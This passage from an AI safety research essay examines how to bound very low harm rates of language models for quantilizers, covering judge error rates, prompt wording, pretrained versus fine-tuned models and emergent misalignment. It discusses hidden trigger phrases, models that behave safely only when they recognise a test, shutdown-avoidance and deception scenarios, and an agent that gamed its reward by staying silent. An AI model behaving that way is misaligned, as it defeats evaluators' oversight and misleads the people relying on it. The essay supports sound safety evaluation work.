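One prompt can refute a claim that the query risk is below 10⁻⁸ for every prompt, but not necessarily a claim about the average. Llama's lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ for a single prompt would show that the harm rate exceeds 10⁻⁸ only if that prompt made up more than 2.4% of the prompt distribution.

An evaluator can try to refute a claim about the harm rate by drawing prompts at random and searching for harmful responses to each. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with requests that could reveal private email addresses, combined with instructions meant to weaken the model's safeguards. For each of five models, they showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution had a query risk above 10%, so the harm rate over the distribution was at least 4.2%. An evaluator would need to repeat the test on ordinary prompts to refute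 a claim about ordinary use.

Red-teaming can also reveal an error in an importance-sampling estimate. Once a search finds a harmful response, the evaluator can compute its probability under both the target and the proposal. In the earlier example with two families of harmful responses, finding one response from the second family would be enough to reveal the error, because any response in that family has a weight of 100,000.

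The evaluator could then build another proposal that produces the second family 10% of the time and take half the draws from each proposal. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 responses from each family, with weights of 0.0002 and 0.002 respectively. The estimate would be about 50 × 0.0002/1,000 + 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is the true query risk in the example. The estimate would still omit a third family that both the search and the proposals missed.

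## Can the prompts and the judge be trusted at such low rates?

Every method so far takes the prompts and the judge's labels as given. But a harm rate depends on the model, the prompt distribution, the sampling settings and the judge, so a bound on it is no longer valid if any of the four changes.

### How much the wording of a request matters

To measure the effect of wording, Angell and colleagues compared the 309 harmful requests from their forecasting test with the 25 rewrites of each. The rewrites were ordinary rephrasings, with no tricks to get around a model's safeguards, but many changed the estimated query risk by orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, a request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated query risk of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, while its riskiest rewrite had an estimated risk of 0.28, about two million times as high.

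The lower figure is uncertain because 10,000 direct samples are too few to confirm a risk that small. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the effect. But direct sampling supports the general pattern. The team sampled 100 responses to each of 100 original requests, then did the same for the riskiest rewrite of each request. The share with at least one harmful response was higher for the rewrites, rising from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

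If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings of the xenophobia request, the average query risk would be at least 0.28/26, or 1.1%. That is about 80,000 times the risk of the original wording. A rare prompt can raise the harm rate of a whole prompt distribution in the same way. If one prompt in 10,000 has a query risk of 0.28, the harm rate is at least 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, even if every other prompt is safe. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then cause harm up to 0.28% of the time.

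Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found a similar effect without importance sampling. They ran five models at temperature 0 on 370 harmful requests, each written in the original English and in four other forms, such as a Chinese translation and a mixture of the two languages. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in another form. Repeating the original wording five times produced no new unsafe responses from the two models they checked, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

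No form was the most dangerous for every model, and the average rate of unsafe responses changed fairly little from one form to another. This is somewhat reassuring, because the cost bound depends on an average. But about a tenth of the responses in these tests were unsafe, so increases on some requests could offset decreases on others. When the harm rate is near 10⁻⁸, a few prompts can account for nearly all the harm. Zhou and colleagues also cut off every response at 256 tokens, so their results leave out any harm that would have come later.

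Both studies started from harmful requests, whereas a quantilizer might mostly receive ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues chose prompts with a fairly high chance of failure so that they could check their estimates by direct sampling. They suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts and estimating how often failures occur across such prompts.

### False alarms and missed harm

Suppose the true harm rate is 10⁻⁶, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 0.1% of harmless ones. For a billion responses, the results would be roughly as follows:

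| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1 million | 999 million |

If a judge wrongly flags about 0.1% of harmless responses, and only about one response in a million is harmful, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every harmful response. Even a model that never caused harm would have a measured rate of about 0.1%, so no model could pass a limit below that.

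Having people recheck the flagged responses solves this problem. To test for a harm rate of 10⁻⁸, an operator might draw 300 million responses, and the judge would wrongly flag about 300,000 of them. At ten seconds per response, rechecking the flagged ones would take about 830 hours, compared with about 830,000 hours to check all 300 million.

Rechecking doesn't recover the 100 harmful responses that the judge missed. People would have to read about ten million unflagged responses to find one of them. If the judge detects a share s of harmful responses and rechecking finds no harm among n samples, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/(sn). Compared with a perfect judge, one that detects 90% of harmful responses raises this bound by about 11%, and one that detects 10% raises it tenfold.

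However, s can differ for each kind of harm. If the judge never detects a certain kind, the only evidence about it comes from the unflagged responses people have read. If they read 30,000 and find no such harm, the upper bound on its rate is 10⁻⁴, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise to 1%. Using the same judge to penalize harmful responses in the utility function wouldn't help, because it would miss this harm there too.

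### The standard correction

An evaluator can also correct the measured rate mathematically. Let r be the true harm rate, s the judge's detection rate, f its false-alarm rate, and g the share of responses it flags. Then

g = sr + f(1 − r),

and solving for r gives

r = (g − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates. The evaluator estimates s and f from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for error in both estimates. In the paper's test on how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

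The correction fails for rare harms because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example above, g is 0.0010009 and f is 0.001. If the evaluator's estimate of f were 1% too low, the corrected harm rate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, twelve times the true value. If it were 1% too high, the corrected rate would be negative.

By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about a billion harmless responses to reduce the standard error to 10⁻⁶. Without a judge, they could reach the same precision by labelling about a million randomly sampled responses. So at this harm rate, using a judge and correcting for its errors takes about a thousand times as many human labels as not using one.

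*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. The test shows that the harm rate is below a limit α only if the share of flagged responses is lower than f + (s − f)α by a margin that allows for sampling error. With α = 10⁻⁸ and the same judge, this threshold is only nine parts in a million above f. Feng and colleagues tested the method only for limits of 1% and above.

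The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration set as on the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration set for several models depends on this assumption. When harm is rare, an evaluator would probably have to take the calibration set's harmful examples from a less safe model. The judge might detect that model's harmful responses more easily than the subtler ones from the base distribution.

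### How often current judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most directly relevant test of judges. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and collected 6,642 responses flagged as harmful by StrongREJECT, the judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests. According to the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, so 22% of the flags were correct and 78% were false alarms. (The paper's text reverses these percentages.) The false-alarm share may be lower for Angell and colleagues' plainly worded requests, because some of the attacks searched for responses that a judge would flag.

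The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. StrongREJECT had already flagged every response in the sample, so these error rates probably don't apply to ordinary refusals, and the study can't measure how often StrongREJECT misses harm. Error rates can also change with the model that wrote the responses. On plain requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

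Adding more judges helped little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges had mislabelled a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell well below 50%, in one case to 17%. If errors were independent, two judges that each missed 10% of harmful responses would let only 1% get past them both.

Other studies measured how often judges miss harm. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), people checked 270 of a judge's labels and found 26 missed cases of subtle harm and 10 false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this divides the missed cases by all 270 responses, including the harmless ones. Based on the paper's other figures, the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless ones.

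*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, misses outnumbered false alarms by 14 to 1 with one prompt and by 20 to 1 with another. Including examples in the prompt reduced the ratio to about 5 to 1. One judge's built-in safety filter often blocked it from assessing the harmful responses. An evaluator should count these cases as flags, because discarding them would make the tested model look safer than it is.

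Some judges agree well with people. Zhou and colleagues used Claude as their judge, and its agreement with a person on 185 responses, corrected for chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Claude and GPT-4o also agreed on 95% of a separate sample of 250 responses. But a 5% disagreement rate is about five million times a harm rate of 10⁻⁸. A detector that looked for fixed phrases missed most of the unsafe responses, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use word lists as judges.

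People don't always agree on what counts as harmful either. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses. After settling their disagreements, they still classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear cases. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so both figures make a typical response look harder to judge than it is. A safety argument still has to define harm precisely enough to classify ambiguous and partly harmful responses, because they could easily outnumber the clearly harmful ones.

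### Harm that the text doesn't show

Some harm can't be detected by reading only the response. Code can look correct and give the right output while containing a security flaw. In the password-style comparison that Reichherzer and colleagues studied, the flaw was in how long the code took to run. Financial or medical advice can sound sensible but be wrong for the person who asked. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harm such as violence.

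A judge's instructions can also exclude the harm done by flawed answers to innocent questions. The StrongREJECT judge, for example, scores how much a response would help someone with a malicious goal, so a low score doesn't show that such an answer is harmless. To find out, an evaluator would need to run the code, test it for security flaws, or ask a specialist to check the advice against the facts of the case. These checks are slower than reading the text, and hundreds of millions of them would rarely be practical.

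Harm can also develop over several turns, even if each response is acceptable by itself. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. In one conversation, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. To assess the agent's reply, a judge had to compare the allergy with the contents of the cart. The automated judge labelled the problem as one of "brand voice", the tone the company wants its agent to use.

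In a batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 distinct defects, while the automated check passed every conversation, mostly because it was designed to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules and ignored the judge's scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted possible defects in 125, but none of these notes caused the check to fail a conversation. The study covers one agent and mostly concerns defects in service, so its detection rates may not apply to dangerous behaviour. But it shows that an evaluator has to test the whole process, from the judge's notes to the final count, because no correction formula can recover the true rate from a process that never flags anything.

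For an agent that uses tools, the evaluator should therefore judge the complete record of messages and actions. Zhang and colleagues mention a benchmark that checks the final state of a database instead of using a language-model judge. Such a check can detect that the agent placed the wrong order, whatever the agent said, but only if the evaluator has specified which final states are acceptable.

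The certificates of Chaudhary and colleagues can cover the chance of a harmful response at any point in a conversation. But a path through a fixed graph of questions doesn't reproduce how real users choose each question based on the model's last answer.

### Rare triggers and recognized tests

Some behaviour may depend on a trigger that rarely appears in the test prompts. If a trigger phrase occurs in one real prompt in ten million, a sample of 300 million real prompts would contain it about 30 times, but synthetic prompts might never contain it.

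A trigger can also become more common after the test. A trigger phrase might appear in one prompt in ten billion during testing, then spread online and appear in one in a thousand. The harm rate from the phrase would rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³ even though the model hadn't changed. If the trigger were a future date, as in Hilton's example of a deceptive model, no sample of current prompts could reveal it.

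The trigger could also be the absence of signs of testing. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but suppose a model recognized 98.9% of conventional tests, about the share GPT-5.2 recognized in OpenAI's study, and behaved safely in all of those. Only 3.3 million of 300 million conventional test prompts would then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If all the responses were harmless, the upper bound would be about 9 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁸, and even this assumes the unrecognized tests resemble real use.

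Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, reduces this problem, but it doesn't rule out a model that notices subtler differences without reporting them.

### Real prompts, reweighting and narrow tasks

The best test prompts are the real tasks given to the quantilizer. An operator could run the system on these tasks without using its answers, and have the judge label every base response it draws. With q = 0.01, three million tasks would supply about 300 million base responses, but only three million independent prompts. The operator would need 300 million separate tasks to bound the rate of harmful outputs at 10⁻⁸, and the result would still describe only past use.

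The operator can allow for changes in use by stating how far the prompt distribution may shift. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common in deployment as it was in testing, the harm rate can rise at most k-fold, by the same reasoning as the cost bound. The quantilizer's probability of harm is then at most kr/q. With k = 10, q = 0.01 and a tolerance of one in a million, r must be at most 10⁻⁹. Showing this takes three billion samples with no harmful outputs.

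This limit isn't necessarily too cautious. In the earlier forecasting example, the riskiest 0.1% of prompts accounted for almost all of the harm rate. If those prompts became 1,000 times as common, the harm rate would rise almost 1,000-fold. No value of k covers prompts that couldn't appear in testing. If such prompts make up a share v of deployment prompts, they can add up to v to the harm rate, so v would have to stay below 10⁻⁸ to meet a harm-rate limit of 10⁻⁸.

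Restricting the quantilizer to a narrow task makes the prompts and the judge easier to trust. Suppose its only task is to turn a table of weather data into a short forecast. One program can generate the tables from a known distribution, and a second can check every number in the forecast against the table. The first program can also generate the tables in deployment, so that the test and deployment distributions match. A narrow task also allows fewer kinds of harm, and a rule can detect a larger share of them.

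The restriction has to be reliable, though. Suppose one in every million prompts the model receives is from outside the task and got past the system's filter. If such prompts have an average query risk of 0.28, they add 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the harm rate, which is 28 times a limit of 10⁻⁸. A task that involves reading web pages or emails is harder to restrict, because outsiders write part of each prompt. The operator also gives up most of the uses that made a general language model seem attractive as a base distribution, and would need a new test for each task added later.

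## Is a pretrained or a fine-tuned model easier to validate?

Restricting the task narrows the range of prompts and harms to test, but the operator still has to choose between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model. A pretrained model continues the text it receives, so its harm rate depends on the text surrounding the task. A fine-tuned model treats the prompt as a request, so its task is clearer and harmful responses are usually rarer.

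### What counts as a harmful continuation

Suppose an operator gives a pretrained model the opening of a work plan and carries out whatever the model writes. The opening could also begin a thriller. If the model continues it as a thriller one time in 1,000, and 1% of those continuations describe something dangerous, one response in 100,000 is a dangerous plan. That rate is 1,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁸ in the earlier examples, although the same passages would be harmless in a novel.

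The evaluator has to define harm by what the system will do with the text. If a program runs the output as code, the judge should assess the effects of running it. The definition also has to specify the document that surrounds the task and where the response ends, because a pretrained model can finish an answer and then start writing something else.

One way to test a pretrained model is to give it unfinished harmful text. Pretrained models don't share one typical rate of harmful completions. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) converted existing sets of harmful requests into prompts of this kind. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with standard pretraining gave harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for a model whose pretraining data had been rewritten and labelled for safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a rate of 9.89% for another pretrained model on completion prompts, and rates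 of 2.92% and 1.01% for versions with reflections on safety in their pretraining data.

Tests can also define harm by the action a model chooses. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, wrote 4,174 scenarios that each offer an AI assistant an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. These tests are closer to how a quantilizer might use a model's output, but like Anthropic's multiple-choice tests, they don't show how often the model would propose the harmful action if it weren't given as an option.

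### Matched comparisons

The table compares pretrained models with fine-tuned versions of the same models.

| Model | Measure | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests not refused | 52.5% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Harmful requests not refused | 70.5% | 14.5% |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model | Harmful responses | 44% | "near-zero" |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model | Harmful action chosen | 45% | 34% |
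| Mistral-7B | Average harmfulness score, from 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The first two rows come from *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which tested each model on 200 direct harmful requests. The 4% for the fine-tuned Llama model is only eight responses, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%. These figures count any response that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. A pretrained Qwen model refused 97.5% of the requests, slightly more than the fine-tuned Llama model, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included conversations with refusals.

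The third row is from *Safety Pretraining*. Its comparison is inexact because the pretrained model completed unfinished texts while the fine-tuned one answered requests.

Fine-tuning increased Mistral's measured harm in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which used the StrongREJECT judge. This judge gives higher scores to harmful answers that are specific and convincing. Based on a reading of sampled responses, the paper concludes that the pretrained model probably scored lower because it followed instructions poorly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also reports that one fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B complied with about 70% of harmful queries. Training a model to follow instructions can therefore increase harm if it doesn't also teach the model to refuse.

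Tice and colleagues found a smaller benefit from fine-tuning. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the harmful action in 45% of 2,671 scenarios before fine-tuning and in 34% afterwards, when the prompt also told it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The fine-tuning data included many safety examples, but these mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, while the scenarios concerned deception and seeking power. A lower rate of one kind of harm may be little evidence of a lower rate of another.

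Changing the pretraining data had a much larger effect. When about 1% of the data described AI systems behaving well in similar scenarios, the pretrained model chose the harmful action 9% of the time. On 1,503 scenarios for which the researchers had written no such documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Even without fine-tuning, this model did better than the fine-tuned standard model, and fine-tuning made it slightly worse.

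None of these tests measures a harm rate on ordinary prompts. If every harmful request that wasn't refused led to a harmful response, the fine-tuned Llama model's harm rate would exceed 10⁻⁸ once harmful requests made up more than one in four million prompts. For the pretrained version, the threshold would be one in 53 million.

### What each estimation method needs

A harm rate is easier to measure when harm is common. Estimating a rate of 44% to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) takes about 130 directly sampled responses, while estimating a rate of 4% takes 2,400. But this only makes it easier to show that a pretrained model fails. Showing that either kind of model has a harm rate below 10⁻⁸ takes the same 300 million samples, with no harmful outputs among them.

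Importance sampling currently suits fine-tuned models better. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues built their proposal distributions by weakening the model's tendency to refuse, and all five of their target models were fine-tuned for safety. A pretrained model that seldom refuses has little refusal to weaken. Its harmful continuations may be rare because the document it is continuing gives no reason to write one. An evaluator could build a proposal by adding text that makes the document more likely to be a thriller, then weight each continuation using its probability under the original document. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to build an unsafe model, but they tested only steering.

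Extrapolating from a less safe model has a similar limitation. Existing methods create the less safe model by reversing safety fine-tuning or removing the refusal direction, so an evaluator of a pretrained model would have to create one another way.

Activation methods don't depend on refusal, but Wu and Hilton tested theirs only on pretrained models with at most four layers. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) provides some evidence that larger pretrained models have useful activations too. It measures how well a detector can use a model's activations to tell harmful prompts from normal ones, as the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random normal one. In two families of Qwen models with under a billion parameters, this chance was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points higher for the pretrained version than for the fine-tuned one. Removing a fine-tuned model's ability to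 refuse barely changed this chance. However, a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, so detecting harmful prompts isn't the same as predicting harmful responses.

Few of the studies discussed so far estimated rare harm in a pretrained model of useful size. Jones and colleagues included two pretrained Claude models, but mostly measured the probability of a fixed text instead of the query risk. Perez and colleagues' Gopher chatbot gave offensive replies often enough to count them directly. The other tests on pretrained models mostly used small story-writing models.

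### Why a predictor of people may be less safe than people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a pretrained model can be unsafe even if the people it imitates would never do the harmful act. A predictor has to allow for uncertainty about how people behave, so in an unfamiliar situation it may give some probability to acts they would never take. An agent that optimizes a score can then exploit that probability.

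Pretraining does little to stop a model from giving a small probability to acts that people never perform, because it mainly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to what people wrote. If the model gives such an act a probability of e, the expected loss rises by −ln(1 − e), or about e. A probability of 10⁻⁴ adds only 0.0001 nats to the loss per response, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to 1%.

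Cohen and colleagues make the argument precise for an idealized predictor, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe human behaviour. A program of L bits starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, and its weight increases if it predicts well.

For any program that predicts people well, there is a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, the predictor initially gives it 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Past data cannot change that ratio, because both programs have made the same predictions so far. When the event occurs, the predictor gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) or more, however safe the people were.

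With Δ = 20, that probability is about one in a million, and any Δ below 27 would make it exceed a limit of 10⁻⁸. But the extra program must describe the event, the goal and a way to search for good actions, which could easily take hundreds of bits. At 200 bits, the formula guarantees a probability of only 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply by at most 100. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a single quantilized response is dangerous. Repeated selection is a greater concern, because each selection at q = 0.01 contributes up to 6.6 bits, so 30 selections can contribute up to about 200.

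The argument also assumes that the triggering event is simple to describe, that an agent can find the reward-seeking behaviour, and that earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues prove that more data helps only very slowly, because new simple events keep occurring. They acknowledge that their idealized predictor is unrealistic.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the 20-nat cap, most of the agent's divergence came early, and staying silent after that added little. A judge model preferred Mixtral's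 own teaching to this agent's 89% of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers would stay silent less often than that, but they didn't measure how often. Silence is also a mild failure that is very easy to describe, so the experiment provides little evidence about complicated harmful plans.

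The cost bound doesn't require faithful imitation, because it uses the model's own harm rate, which includes any probability the model wrongly gives to harmful acts. But the test measures that rate only in the situations it covers, and the concern about unfaithful imitation is about situations that no test has included. This concern also applies to fine-tuned models, which start as predictors of text and can encounter situations that their fine-tuning didn't cover.

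Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which gives each act the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible program. If three plausible programs give an act probabilities of 1%, 0.001% and zero, the cautious predictor gives it zero. The leftover probability goes to requesting help from a person. If the true description of human behaviour is among the plausible programs, the predictor never makes an act more likely than it would be for a person. A quantilizer built on this predictor would then be at most 1/q times as likely as a person to cause harm. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

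### Why a bound expires when training continues

A bound applies to one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Further training can raise the harm rate, even when the data is harmless. In *Safety Pretraining*, researchers taught the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model to refuse, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, and its rate of harmful responses rose to 38.8%. The paper calls the earlier rate "near-zero" but also calls the increase nearly fourfold, which would put the earlier rate at about 10%. In either case, training on mathematics undid much of the safety fine-tuning.

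*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports similar damage from fine-tuning on Dolly, a general dataset of instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, three Llama and Qwen models had average harmfulness scores of 0.20 to 0.30 on plainly worded harmful requests, substantially higher than before fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness across their models, though they searched 40 training configurations for the most harmful result.

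A narrow flaw in the training data can have much broader effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe models that behaved badly on unrelated questions after being fine-tuned to write insecure code. They first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

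Later work found the effect in other models and with other kinds of data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. That test used 30 responses to each of eight prompts, which is enough to detect a large change but far too few to bound a small one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations had similar effects on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It also notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests, so repeating only a refusal test after an update could miss the change.

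Inspecting the new training data isn't a reliable safeguard either. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. However, the fine-tuned models' average scores usually differed from those of the pretrained model. An evaluator could use such predictions to choose what to retest, but they don't set an upper limit on the fine-tuned model's harm rate.

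Fine-tuning can also make the new rate of harmful outputs harder to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of models that became incoherent after fine-tuning, which made the judge's safety labels unreliable. An apparent fall in harm could simply reflect a loss of ability.

### When a bound can transfer

A bound can transfer if the new model makes no harmful response much more likely than the tested model does. Let B(y) be the tested model's probability of response y, B′(y) the new model's, and M a number such that

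B′(y) ≤ M × B(y)

for every harmful response to every prompt. Adding up over harmful responses and averaging over prompts, as in the cost bound, shows that the new harm rate is at most M times the tested rate r. A quantilizer built on the new model then causes harm with a probability of at most Mr/q.

A small average difference between the models doesn't guarantee similar rates of harmful output. If they differ in only 0.1% of their total probability, that 0.1% could consist entirely of new harmful responses, giving a rate 100,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁸. Capping the increase in each token's probability also gives a guarantee that weakens quickly with length. If no token becomes more than 1% more likely, a 200-token response can become at most 7.3 times as likely, but with a cap of 10% per token the factor is about 190 million.

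As with a proposal model, samples can't establish such a cap, but an operator could enforce it. A program would draw a response from the new model, compute its probability under both models, and accept it with probability M × B(y)/B′(y), or always if that number exceeds 1. If it rejected the response, it would return a fixed, harmless refusal. No harmful response could then be more than M times as likely as it is under the tested model.

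This would work well only for small updates. If fine-tuning makes typical responses more likely by 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and with M = 10 the program would accept only one in 2,200 of them. After a larger update, testing the new checkpoint from scratch would probably be more practical.

### Which model is the better candidate?

A pretrained model's rate of harmful outputs is easier to measure when such outputs are common, but this mostly makes the model easier to reject. A model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests is more likely to meet a strict limit on that rate, at least for the kinds of harm its training covered, and more of the existing estimators suit it. However, the same training makes the remaining harmful outputs rarer, so their rate is harder to measure.

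The fine-tuned model is therefore the better starting point for a quantilizer, provided that the operator tests the exact checkpoint and does not train it further. A pretrained model with carefully chosen training data, such as the one Tice and colleagues built, would be an exception if its advantage also held for open-ended responses. Even that model chose the harmful action in 9% of the main scenarios, so careful pretraining would still have to reduce harm by many orders of magnitude on the prompts the quantilizer receives.
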